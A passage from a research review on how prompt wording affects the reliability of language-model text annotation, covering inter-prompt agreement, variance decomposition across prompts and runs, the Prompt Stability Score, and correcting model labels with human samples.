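Two recent findings at the other extreme come from small models and short prompts. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, introduces inter-prompt reliability, modelled on the agreement between human coders. It treats each wording as a separate coder. For two prompts $i$ and $j$ and $N$ texts, agreement is the share of texts that get the same label $p(x)$ from both:

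$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[p_i(x)=p_j(x)\big]$$

The reliability of a set of prompts is the average of $A_{ij}$ over all pairs, reported with its standard deviation. Liu wrote 20 prompts for each of two tasks and ran them on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.

In one task, the models sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a person, a number or an entity. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the wording, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini's best prompt told it to examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer. Its worst asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Both prompts listed the six categories without defining them, so the line between a "description" and an "entity" was unclear, and a small change in wording can apparently move it. Taking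 the majority label from ten prompts raised GPT-4o mini's average agreement from 0.71 to about 0.95, though a vote can't remove errors that most of the prompts share.

In the other task, the models graded 1,200 political claims on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Liu reports that these labels were far more stable and suggests that the models' factual knowledge anchors them. That conclusion depends on how one measures agreement. Liu's main analysis gave partial credit for nearby grades, and on this measure the models' closeness to the correct grade barely changed with the wording. But a high score on this measure is easy to get. If the grades are evenly spaced, a labeller that gave every claim the same middle grade would score 0.70, and Llama scored 0.71. When Liu counted only identical labels, agreement between pairs of prompts was between 0.46 and 0.71, no better than GPT-4o mini's average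 on the supposedly unstable task. The standard deviation of the agreement was low, but this only means that most pairs of prompts disagreed about equally often.

*The signal is the ceiling* (2026), which used language models to rate people's experiences from their written survey answers, also found that ratings could be close without matching exactly. Across four combinations of prompt and model, the ratings for 93.5% of 9,961 sessions stayed within one point of each other. But GPT-4.1-mini gave exactly the same rating as one of the GPT-4.1 runs in only 47% of sessions. These differences may be acceptable to a researcher who needs an average, but one who turns the ratings into categories, such as satisfied and dissatisfied, might find that many people change category.

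Some of the disagreement between prompts may be noise. Liu does not report repeated runs of the same prompt. Çelebi and Penczynski cite studies in which 8–12% of labels changed when researchers reran an identical prompt. Noise of that size could explain part of the disagreement over the political claims, but it could hardly explain a 26-point range in accuracy on 500 questions.

The clearest difference between the stable and unstable results seems to be whether the prompt supplies the information the task requires. A full codebook supplies it for strategic reasoning. For familiar qualities such as patriotism, the name alone may be enough, which would explain why GABRIEL's ratings were stable even with very plain prompts. Model size also matters, but its effect is hard to isolate because the studies with the least stable labels also used the weakest models. Baumann and colleagues cite a large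 experiment by Atreja and colleagues (2025), *What's in a prompt?*, as further evidence that small changes to a prompt alter labels. The experiment measured compliance as well as accuracy, which matters because a prompt can change the data just by making a model more likely to give an answer that is not on the list.

The effect of a prompt change can depend on the concept being labelled, even with the same texts and model. Pita describes research in which models coded texts for moral values. In one collection of texts, the model found appeals to authority 96% more often than human coders did, but 38% less often once the prompt included worked examples. Results for care, another of the values, stayed stable when the prompt changed. Human coders also agreed with one another more about care than about authority.

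Baumann and colleagues, who studied a much larger set of tasks, found no significant correlation between how well the human annotators agreed on a task and how often the models' labels led to a wrong conclusion.

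## Why intuition predicts these effects badly

Desai and colleagues found that researchers who label text with a model often choose its prompt by intuition. There are at least four possible reasons why this works poorly. Models may react to different things than people do. The effect of one choice in a prompt may depend on the others. The best prompt may not resemble a good instruction. A small change may disturb a model's internal processing in ways that nobody can see from the text. All four could be true at once, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

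### Instructions written for people

Most people learn to write instructions by writing them for other people. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested how far that experience carries over to models by giving people and models the same changed instructions. The tasks included rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion in it. Five open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, answered each item 100 times per prompt. For each of ten prompts, ten people answered each item, and nobody saw more than one prompt per task.

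The table shows how far the answers moved from those under the original prompt, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions differ more. The last column gives the result of a significance test on the people's answers.

| Change | Task | Five models | People | Significant for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conjunction changed | Offensiveness | 0.03–0.10 | 0.31 | No |
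| Labels in capitals | Offensiveness | 0.11–0.45 | 0.30 | No |
| Misspelled labels | Offensiveness | 0.09–0.51 | 0.29 | No |
| Labels in reverse order | Offensiveness | 0.18–0.48 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Finer or coarser scale | Offensiveness | 0.35–0.57 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Misspelled labels | Emotion | 0.14–0.35 | 0.34 | Yes |
| Synonyms as labels | Emotion | 0.35–0.48 | 0.44 | Yes |
| "Be careful with your answer" | Emotion | 0.04–0.09 | 0.34 | Yes |

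The human scores hardly vary from row to row. Even changing a conjunction gives 0.31, almost as much as using a new scale. With only ten answers per item, two groups of people would look different even if they had read identical instructions, so noise alone seems to produce a human score of about 0.3. The higher average for people (0.32, compared with 0.22 for models) therefore doesn't mean that people are more sensitive.

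The significance tests are a better guide. New sets of labels clearly changed the answers of both people and models. Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that people cope better than models with typing errors and reordered labels. This is mostly true, but reversing the labels shifted people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelling them shifted people's emotion labels. Asking them to be careful significantly affected people and barely affected models, though with 18 such tests, about one would be significant by chance.

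The study also reports that the effect of a change varied far more for models (a standard deviation of 0.14) than for people (0.03). Part of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the changes. They picked six of the nine because those had the largest, middling or smallest effects on the models, which widens the range for models but not for people.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, used wording changes that shift people's answers in a known direction. For example, people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and to pick options near the top of a written list. The researchers applied five such changes to questions from Pew, a US polling organisation, along with three kinds of misspelling that earlier research had found harmless to people. They collected 50 answers per question from each of nine models.

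No model followed the human pattern for all five changes, and misspellings significantly affected every model's answers. Llama-2-70B came closest to people, but misspellings still shifted its answers in three of the five groups of questions. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more helpful, made the Llama-2 models less like people in this respect. Where misspellings had a significant effect both before and after this training, the effect was on average 81% larger afterwards.

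These models are old, and the comparison relies on published findings about people instead of a new survey. One type of misspelling also scrambled the inner letters of every longer word, producing questions about whether "pvarite citziens" should fly drones. But Romanou and colleagues found that typos remain a problem for newer models.

A phrase that would help a human reader can also make a model's answers worse. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) had the open model Gemma 3 rate 2,870 research articles. The ratings correlated better with the reference scores when the prompt did not say they should be "based on the title and abstract". A human reviewer would want to know that the rest of the article was missing. Asking for lower scores lowered them but also weakened the correlation.

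It is well established that models and people react differently to some changes. Researchers may guess wrong because they picture a human reader, but this is conjecture, since none of these studies examined how researchers choose prompts. Researchers may also misjudge people, as Webson and Pavlick did when they assumed that irrelevant instructions would confuse human readers.

### Choices that depend on each other

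If the choices in a prompt interact, someone who knew the effect of each one in one prompt could still be wrong about its effect in another. Suppose a researcher can put a colon or a dash after each field label and write the labels in lower case or capitals. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Lower case | Capitals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Dash | 70% | 60% | 65% |
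| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

On average, neither choice has any effect. Yet changing either one always moves accuracy by 10 points. Code the colon as $x_1 = 1$ and the dash as $x_1 = -1$, and lower case as $x_2 = 1$ and capitals as $x_2 = -1$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 65 + 0\,x_1 + 0\,x_2 - 5\,x_1x_2,$$

and the whole effect is in the last term.

Suppose a prompt with a colon and lower case gets 60% accuracy. A researcher who starts with that prompt finds that switching to capitals or to a dash raises accuracy by 10 points, but that making both changes brings it back to 60%. A colleague who starts with a dash and lower case will find that capitals lower accuracy by 10 points. Both have measured correctly, but they will give others conflicting advice. With ten two-way choices, there are 45 pairs that could interact and 1,024 possible prompts, far more than anyone could learn by experience.

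Real prompts are less extreme. Habba and colleagues could find good prompts by tuning each choice separately, so some choices have a consistent effect on average. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) reported another consistent effect in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, an earlier version of the labelling experiment that Baumann and colleagues cite. Asking for a number instead of a label made all three models they tested less accurate and less likely to give a valid answer, but the best overall set-up differed between tasks. It is still unclear how strongly formatting choices interact, partly because the irregular results that Sclar and colleagues found for small format changes could be due to chance.

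There is stronger evidence that a prompt's effect depends on the model. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each user request in a set, then checked and corrected them by hand. Seven models answered every version, and GPT-4 Turbo estimated how likely each reply was to beat its own. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29% across all versions, 55% on the best version of each request and 9% on the worst.

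To see whether the models agreed on which versions were good, the researchers ranked the versions of each request for each model and computed a measure of agreement called Kendall's $W$. With $R_i$ for the sum of the ranks that version $i$ gets from all $k$ models, and $n$ for the number of versions, it can be written as

$$W = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_n)}{k^2(n^2-1)/12}.$$

The denominator is the variance the sums would have if every model ranked the versions in the same order, so identical rankings give 1. Cao and colleagues report weak agreement among all seven models (0.238) and moderate agreement within model families.

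The figures for families are misleading, however, because unrelated rankings from $k$ models give an average $W$ of $1/k$, which is 0.5 for two models. It is fairer to compare the average rank correlation between pairs of models, which is $(kW-1)/(k-1)$ if there are no ties.

| Models compared | Number of models | Kendall's $W$ | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma family | 2 | 0.548 | 0.10 |
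| Llama family | 3 | 0.443 | 0.16 |
| One 7B model each from Llama, Gemma and Mistral | 3 | 0.401 | 0.10 |
| All | 7 | 0.238 | 0.11 |

By this measure, two models from the same family agree hardly more than any other two. The same is true of which version of a request works worst. The two Gemma models had the same worst version in 13% of cases, and with 11 versions chance alone would give 9%. Noise in the replies and in the judge's ratings lowers all these correlations, so the true agreement is probably somewhat higher. Still, someone who knew which wordings suit one of these models would know little about which suit another.

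### Good prompts that look wrong

The third explanation is that a good prompt and a good instruction are different things. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) studied this with predictors simple enough to let them try every possible prompt. The predictors work with sequences of zeros and ones, like coin flips.

Suppose the training data contain flips of two kinds of coin, equally common. One lands heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. A user wants the predictor to behave like the 70% coin and may show it a few flips as a prompt. The natural choice is a typical sample, such as seven heads and three tails. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, an ideal predictor's odds in favour of the 70% coin are

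$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.2}\right)^{h}\left(\frac{0.3}{0.8}\right)^{t} = 3.5^{h} \times 0.375^{t}.$$

A prompt of seven heads and three tails favors the 70% coin over the 20% coin by 339 to 1. Five heads in a row favor it by 525 to 1 with half as many flips. The best prompt of any given length is all heads, though a 70% coin rarely produces such a run. The prompt works by ruling out the 20% coin, and every tail makes that coin more likely.

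The same prompt would work badly with different training data. If every possible bias had been equally common in the training data, the predictor would give heads a probability of 92% after ten heads in a row, but 67%, close to the target, after seven heads and three tails. Which prompt is better therefore depends on the training data, which users of commercial language models seldom know much about.

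A second experiment tested expert demonstrations. The predictors learned from records of players choosing between two slot machine arms. In each record, one player made eight plays on one pair of arms and then 300 on a new pair. The players ranged from random to expert, so the first eight plays were a clue to how skilfully the player would continue. Wenliang and colleagues then searched all possible eight-play prompts for those that led the predictor to win the most.

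Demonstrations by the expert player did worse than the best prompts, and also worse than a handwritten prompt that stuck with one arm throughout. The best prompts also explored little and kept choosing the arm that paid more. The reason is probably the same as with the coins. An expert tries both arms at first, which looks much like random play, whereas a random player would rarely stay with the better arm. An optimal prompt achieved the same winnings as an expert demonstration at a quarter of the length.

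This doesn't mean that shorter prompts are better in general. In the coin experiments, when longer prompts were allowed, the best prompt never got shorter and sometimes suddenly got much longer. Earlier studies that found short prompts best may have searched too few of the long ones, which are far more numerous.

The result is certain for these simple predictors, because the search was exhaustive, but it is a plausible conjecture for language models. The researchers ran a small check on GPT-2 and Gemma 3, using prompts meant to make the models expect positive or negative film reviews. The best prompt didn't always express the intended sentiment. The search rarely found the best prompt when it used 250 test reviews, and it needed about 1,700 to find it half the time.

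Developers train chat models to follow instructions, which should bring the best prompt closer to a clear request. Any remaining difference between the two might explain why a prompt written by an expert forecaster made forecasts worse in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, but nobody has tested this.

### What happens inside the model

Two studies from 2026 look for the source of prompt sensitivity in a model's internal processing. A language model passes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers called a hidden state. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compare the hidden states $h_0$ and $h_1$ of two prompts with the same meaning. If the states are close, the difference in the log probability of the next token $y$ is approximately

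$$\log P(y \mid h_1) - \log P(y \mid h_0) \approx g \cdot (h_1 - h_0),$$

where the gradient $g$ describes how the log probability responds to small changes in each number. Its size can't exceed the product of two lengths:

$$|g \cdot (h_1 - h_0)| \le \|g\| \, \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

The prompts would have to give similar answers if this upper limit were close to zero. In an image classifier the researchers trained, pictures of the same kind of object mostly moved closer together from layer to layer. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning instead grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the upper limit rose with it. On open-ended requests, typing errors moved one model's hidden states the most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then paraphrases. A typo can split a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, but a careful human reader might expect paraphrases to have the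 largest effect because they change whole words.

A high upper limit allows a large effect but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 70 apart. The limit is then 7, enough to change a probability by a factor of about 1,100. But if the difference between the states is at right angles to the gradient, the probability doesn't change. If the difference had a random direction in a space with 3,000 dimensions, the typical change would be about 14%, because two random directions in such a space are nearly at right angles. The approximation is also meant for small distances, and 70 may be too large.

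The contrast with the image classifier is also weaker than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's states to length 1 before comparing them, so no distance could exceed 2. They can't have done this for the language models, where distances reached 70. Hidden states in language models generally get longer from layer to layer, so some of the increase in distance may come from the increase in length. In a further test, making the two hidden states identical at one layer reduced sensitivity, but we would expect this under almost any explanation, because less difference then reaches the later layers.

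The study also tested how much the template around a question matters, using models with at most 4 billion parameters. For nearly all of them, the template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's raw score than the question did. A template that raised the scores of all the options equally would contribute to this result without changing which option the model chose.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, break a model's output into contributions from combinations of words. They hide some words of a question and record $v$, the log-odds of the correct answer given the words that remain. For two words $a$ and $b$, the joint effect is

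$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\text{neither}).$$

This is the same calculation that gave the interaction in the two-by-two table, 60 − 70 − 70 + 60 = −20, but applied to words in a question instead of choices in a configuration. For larger groups of words, the formula adds or subtracts $v$ for each subset of the group.

In one example, a model had to pick which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its answer from right to wrong. The joint effect of the words "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When a template change altered the answer, about half of the important joint effects reversed direction. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of them either reversed or changed in size by more than a factor of two.

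Qin and colleagues summarise these changes in a score that runs from 0 for no change to 2 if every effect reverses. Across 50 open models and five templates, the score ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B. Even the most stable model changed a lot internally, since a single effect would score 1.27 if it became about four and a half times as large. Scores were lower for larger models, models trained to follow instructions, and prompts with solved examples, and higher for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These factors mainly affected the contributions of small groups of words, while those of large groups stayed unstable.

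Part of that last result may come from the arithmetic. The joint effect of ten words combines 1,024 values of $v$. If each value shifts slightly and independently when the template changes, the shifts add up to about 32 times the size of one. The joint effects also sum to the final output, so large changes in them can cancel out, and a model that is unstable by this measure can still give the same answer.

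Both studies describe what changes inside a model when its prompt changes. Neither shows why a particular capital letter or comma helps on one question and hurts on another, or tests whether its measure could be used to predict which of two prompts would work better.

### Attempts to predict the effects

*Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (Gonen, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) tries to predict which prompts will work, and one of its examples shows how hard this is for a human reader. When the large model OPT sorted news articles by topic, it was right 41% of the time after "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71% after "What is the most accurate label for this news article?". A third question, "What is the best way to describe this article?", scored 68% without mentioning labels. This weakens the explanation that is easy to give in hindsight, which is that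 the second question did better because it mentioned labels and a list of labels followed.

The researchers proposed that models do better with prompts that resemble their training text. They measured this by perplexity, which is low if the model finds each token $t_i$ of a text easy to predict from the ones before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

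They compared roughly 100 to 180 prompts per task. If the idea is right, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy should be negative.

| Task | OPT (175B) | Bloom (176B) |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Encyclopedia topics | −0.51 | −0.35 |
| Emotions | −0.30 | −0.48 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.20 | −0.59 |
| Grammar | −0.04 | −0.25 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.18 | −0.20 |
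| Film reviews | 0.14 | −0.08 |

Perplexity predicts a prompt's accuracy well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. A correlation of −0.77 accounts for 59% of the variation in accuracy between prompts, while a correlation of −0.20 accounts for only 4%. Choosing prompts by perplexity raised accuracy by about two points on average.

Cao and colleagues found that neither perplexity nor hidden states identified the worst paraphrase of a request for later chat models. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) found that in the hidden states of Llama-2-13B-chat, the worst paraphrase tended to be further from the original request than the average paraphrase was. This is a tendency in one model, and a distant paraphrase may still work well.

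Another signal is how easily a model's answer changes when someone alters the text it has to judge. *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) found that prompts that produced steadier answers were also more accurate, with a correlation of −0.88 between sensitivity and accuracy. The correlation was weaker, at −0.55, when the model always chose the most likely token. Both figures pool several models. A better model is likely to be both steadier and more accurate, so the correlation could be high even if sensitivity couldn't separate good prompts from bad ones for a single model. The method also requires running the model many times under each prompt, so it is more a simple test than a prediction.

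The most direct attempt is a benchmark by Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*. They took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and the harder HotpotQA and had language models write nine variants of each. The task is to predict whether a model will answer each version correctly. The table gives the first of the study's two nearly identical sets of results. The last row was calculated from the study's figures for this report.

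| Method | TriviaQA, correct predictions | HotpotQA, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Llama 3.1 whether it can answer | 47% | 17% |
| Asking Mistral-NeMo whether it can answer | 50% | 37% |
| Predictor trained on other questions | 65% | 71% |
| Always predicting a wrong answer | 55% | 89% |

The models were far too confident about their own answers. Llama predicted success on almost every prompt, but only about 11% of the HotpotQA prompts led to a correct answer. Because success was so rare, always predicting failure beats every method on HotpotQA. The trained predictor still learned something, since its predictions of success there were right 22% of the time, twice the base rate.

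Even these modest scores probably overstate how well the methods predict the effects of wording. A predictor can score well on this benchmark by identifying hard questions, even if it can't distinguish the versions of a question that the model will answer correctly from those it won't. A stricter test would use only questions that the model answers correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others, and would score predictors on telling those versions apart.

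No published study appears to have asked researchers to predict the effects of prompt changes before measuring them. The evidence against intuition is therefore partly indirect: the effects are irregular, automatic predictors have failed, and the data did not support a few expectations, such as the expectation in the small 2026 project on honesty, persuasion and sycophancy that tone would matter more than typos.

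Li, Papay and Klinger came closest to forecasting these effects, and they were fairly successful. Before their experiment, they sorted about 40 changes per task into neutral ones, which they thought would not affect people, and sensitive ones, which they thought would. The sensitive changes had a larger average effect in all 20 combinations of model and task, with a mean divergence of 0.22, compared with 0.10 for the neutral changes. The sorting failed for some kinds of change. Reordering the labels counted as neutral but had large effects on several models, while emotional wording such as "Respond fast!" counted as sensitive but had little effect. Intuition may thus be a fair guide to which kinds of change are risky, even if it can't be used to predict whether a particular change will help or hurt.

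A proper test of intuition would record the predicted direction of each effect before measuring it. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) did this with models proposing changes to machine learning code. When asked to improve a score, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. When asked to make the score worse, the models accidentally improved it with 15% to 27% of their ideas. Nobody has published comparable figures for researchers editing prompts.

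## Building an instrument that does not rely on intuition

Researchers who can't predict how a rewording will affect a model can still measure the effect, but only if their study includes more than one wording. Planning such a study starts before the first call to the model.

### Defining the question and choosing the prompts

The first step is to define the construct, the property the researcher wants to measure. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, tell economists to describe the measurement they would make if time and money were unlimited. Usually, that would mean having an expert read every text carefully. In a study of hostile posts, the definition has to settle whether sarcasm and insults to public figures count as hostile. Without a definition, nobody can tell whether two prompts measure the same property or whether a label is wrong.

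Next, the researcher lists every choice in the configuration and decides which to hold fixed and which to vary. Messing varies the wording but keeps the task, texts, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method the same. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, would also vary the requested output format. Messing's exam data are a reason for caution, because the one prompt that did not specify an answer format would have obscured the differences between the others.

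Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent before any data are collected. In larger studies, experts can check a sample. Romanou and colleagues had a judge model inspect 100 altered questions for each combination of test and change, and three experts labelled 35 for each of the riskier combinations. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question still contained all the crucial information. Human judgment is well suited to such checks, because readers can decide whether two prompts ask the same thing without guessing how a model will respond.

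Trying all the wordings on a small set of labelled texts is an unreliable way to pick the best one. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the prompt that most often came first did so in only about 40% of trials with 50 arithmetic problems, and typically in no more than 60% with 200 problems. Keeping only the winner also discards information about how much the results vary.

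### The noise floor and option order

The researcher then has to measure how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each of a set of requests 20 times at various temperatures and recorded whether Llama 3.1 8B refused. A single run matched the majority of the 20 for 92.5% of the requests, and the majority of three runs matched it for 95%. A low temperature makes repeated runs more alike but, as Kishore points out, does not reduce the variation between prompts.

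If the prompt lists possible labels, the software can shuffle them for every text and record the order. Position bias then no longer favours the same label every time, and researchers can use the record to measure the bias. This requires fewer model calls than averaging over several orders for each text.

### Splitting the error into its sources

In a pilot study, every prompt rates every text at least twice, which makes it possible to separate the sources of error. Suppose a model rates posts for hostility from 0 to 10. The rating of post $i$ under prompt $p$ on run $r$ is a sum:

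$$Y_{ipr} = \mu + a_i + b_p + c_{ip} + e_{ipr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is how far the post is above or below it, and $b_p$ is how much the prompt raises ratings in general. The interaction $c_{ip}$ is the extra effect of this prompt on this post, and $e_{ipr}$ is the noise in the run. A rating of 8 might consist of an average of 5, plus 2 for the post, 0.3 for the prompt and 1.2 for the interaction, minus 0.5 for noise.

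If these parts vary independently, their variances add up, and standard statistical software can estimate them from the pilot. Suppose the estimates are 4.0 for posts, 0.09 for prompts, 0.8 for the interaction and 1.0 for runs. The general effect of the prompt then accounts for only 1.5% of the variance of a single rating, which looks harmless. But for an average over $N$ posts, $P$ prompts and $R$ runs of each combination, the error variance is

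$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{post}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{NP} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{NPR}.$$

More runs shrink only the last term, and only more prompts shrink the second. Someone who wants to rank individual posts needs a different figure, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between posts as the model sees them. When all posts get the same prompts, it is

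$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{post}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{post}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}/P + \sigma^2_{\text{run}}/(PR)}.$$

The table applies both formulas to the invented variances.

| Design | Calls | Standard error of the average | Reliability of one post's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 posts, 1 prompt, 1 run | 200 | 0.345 | 0.69 |
| 200 posts, 1 prompt, 10 runs | 2,000 | 0.338 | 0.82 |
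| 200 posts, 5 prompts, 2 runs | 2,000 | 0.198 | 0.94 |
| 200 posts, 10 prompts, 1 run | 2,000 | 0.173 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 posts, 1 prompt, 1 run | 2,000 | 0.305 | 0.69 |
| 2,000 posts, each with one of 10 prompts at random | 2,000 | 0.109 | 0.68 |

Running one prompt ten times takes 2,000 calls, ten times as many as a single run, and barely reduces the error of the average. Dividing the same 2,000 calls among ten prompts cuts the error by about half. Researchers with plenty of posts can reduce it further by giving each post one of the ten prompts at random, though this is a poor way to rate individual posts.

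Many studies use the design in the fifth row. The usual formula would give its standard error as $\sqrt{5.8/2000} \approx 0.054$, less than a fifth of the true figure, because it has no term for the choice of prompt. Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot replies. There, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge model and one prompt worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the correct value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result from that one model and prompt.

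Messing also tested how to spend a fixed budget on MMLU questions. The best plan added questions first, then prompts once the pool of 200 questions ran out. At large budgets, its error was about half that of a plan with only one prompt. Running every call three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as the best plan's. In the safety ratings, three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight runs cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Most of the gain in the safety ratings came from using several judges.

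Two other papers derive similar limits on the value of repetition. *Beyond the Singular* shows that repeated runs do not reduce the variance between questions. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that, for judge models, extra repeats at a fixed budget reduce only part of the noise between calls.

Kishore extends the calculation to several models, using simulated ratings of requests written by learners of English. Repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed closely, at about 0.93, but reliability was 0.74 when other prompts and models counted as equally acceptable. Using five runs raised it to 0.78, four prompts to 0.84, and two prompts on each of two models to 0.88. Kishore chose the underlying variances, so these figures illustrate the calculation but are not evidence of how much real models disagree.

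### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, propose a check that requires no human labels. Their Prompt Stability Score is Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between human coders:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance with the same mix of labels. The correction for chance matters most when a label is rare. If two prompts disagree on 5% of posts, alpha is 0.90 when each prompt labels half the posts hostile, but 0.47 when each labels only 5% of them hostile.

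One version of the score compares the labels from 30 runs of the same prompt. The other compares the labels from different paraphrases of the prompt, which the researchers had a program write to stray further and further from the original. They tried both on 12 labelling tasks with GPT-3.5. Repeated runs mostly scored above 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Agreement across paraphrases fell as the paraphrases got looser, and on some tasks it fell quickly even while they still made sense. A newer OpenAI model was steadier on most of the worst tasks, but not on guessing people's votes from profiles that left out their party and ideology. The three million labels cost about $158, and a 2% sample, for about $3, would have shown the basic trends on most tasks.

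The score doesn't cover changes to the answer format, because the researchers kept that part of the prompt constant. More seriously, it measures agreement rather than accuracy. Barrie and colleagues list high stability as a sign that the construct is valid, but they acknowledge that a stable model may be consistently wrong. In the invented study of hostile posts in groups A and B, the original and reworded prompts have an alpha of 0.95, although one of them produced a false difference between the groups.

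A bias that all the prompts share can raise reliability. In Kishore's simulation, the models gave longer texts extra credit and the human raters did not. Since every prompt and model had this bias, the reliability calculation treated its effect as a real difference between texts. With four prompts and three models, reliability was 0.93 and the average rating correlated at 0.88 with the human average. The bias became visible only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human ratings with the length of the text.

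### Human labels

The next step is to have people label a random sample of the texts. The researcher can then check how often the model is wrong, and whether its errors are related to any variable in the analysis, such as group membership or text length.

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using human labels to prevent wrong conclusions. Replacing some model labels with human ones, without any statistical correction, left false positives at 30% to 38%. Analysing only 100 human labels lowered them to about 10%.

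That result is less impressive than it sounds, because tests on small samples rarely detect anything. Even random labels produced few false positives in the same study. If 30% of posts in one group and 35% in another were hostile, a test on 50 hand-labelled posts from each group would detect the difference only about 8% of the time. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%, compared with 31% for the best models. If researchers can get only very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model can lower the overall risk.

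### Correcting the model's errors

A statistical correction uses the human labels to estimate the model's average error and then removes it. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model labels post $i$ hostile and 0 if not, and let $h_i$ be the human label. If people check $n$ random posts out of $N$, the corrected share of hostile posts is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}} m_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} (h_i - m_i).$$

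In the invented study, the model labels 34.7% of group B's posts hostile when given the reworded prompt. People who check a random sample will find, on average, a hostile share 4.7 points lower than the model did, so the corrected share is 30.0%. For group A, the correction is 0.5 points and the result is also 30.0%. On average, the correction removes the false difference between the groups, whatever caused the model's errors, as long as the human labels are right.

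The price is precision. Suppose people check 200 of the 1,000 posts in each group.

| Method | Average difference found (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | 4.6 |
| Model labels, corrected | 0 | 3.3 |

The corrected estimate is more precise than one based on the human labels alone because the model's errors vary less than the labels do. If the model were very inaccurate, its errors would vary more than the labels, and this simple correction would make the estimate less precise. The uncorrected estimate has the smallest standard error but is centred on the wrong number. The correction makes real differences harder to detect. With a standard error of 3.3 points, a test would detect a true difference of 5 points only about a third of the time.

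Baumann and colleagues tested two corrections of this kind. Design-based Supervised Learning applies the principle to regressions. Confidence-Driven Inference has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong, corrects for this uneven sampling, and adjusts how much weight the model's labels get. With 100 human labels, Confidence-Driven Inference brought the false positive rate down to the intended 5%. The corrections also raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. This comparison makes the uncorrected mixtures look better than they are, because they find more of the real effects partly by reporting so many effects, real or not.

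Ludwig and colleagues found that corrected estimates are often more precise than estimates from human labels alone, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that 1,000 human labels alone gave the best balance of errors. Dataset size may explain part of the difference. Baumann and colleagues used at most about 10,000 texts per task, often far fewer, and in some cases people had labelled up to 70% of them. The model's labels can't add much when people have already labelled so many of the texts, but they could in a collection of a million.

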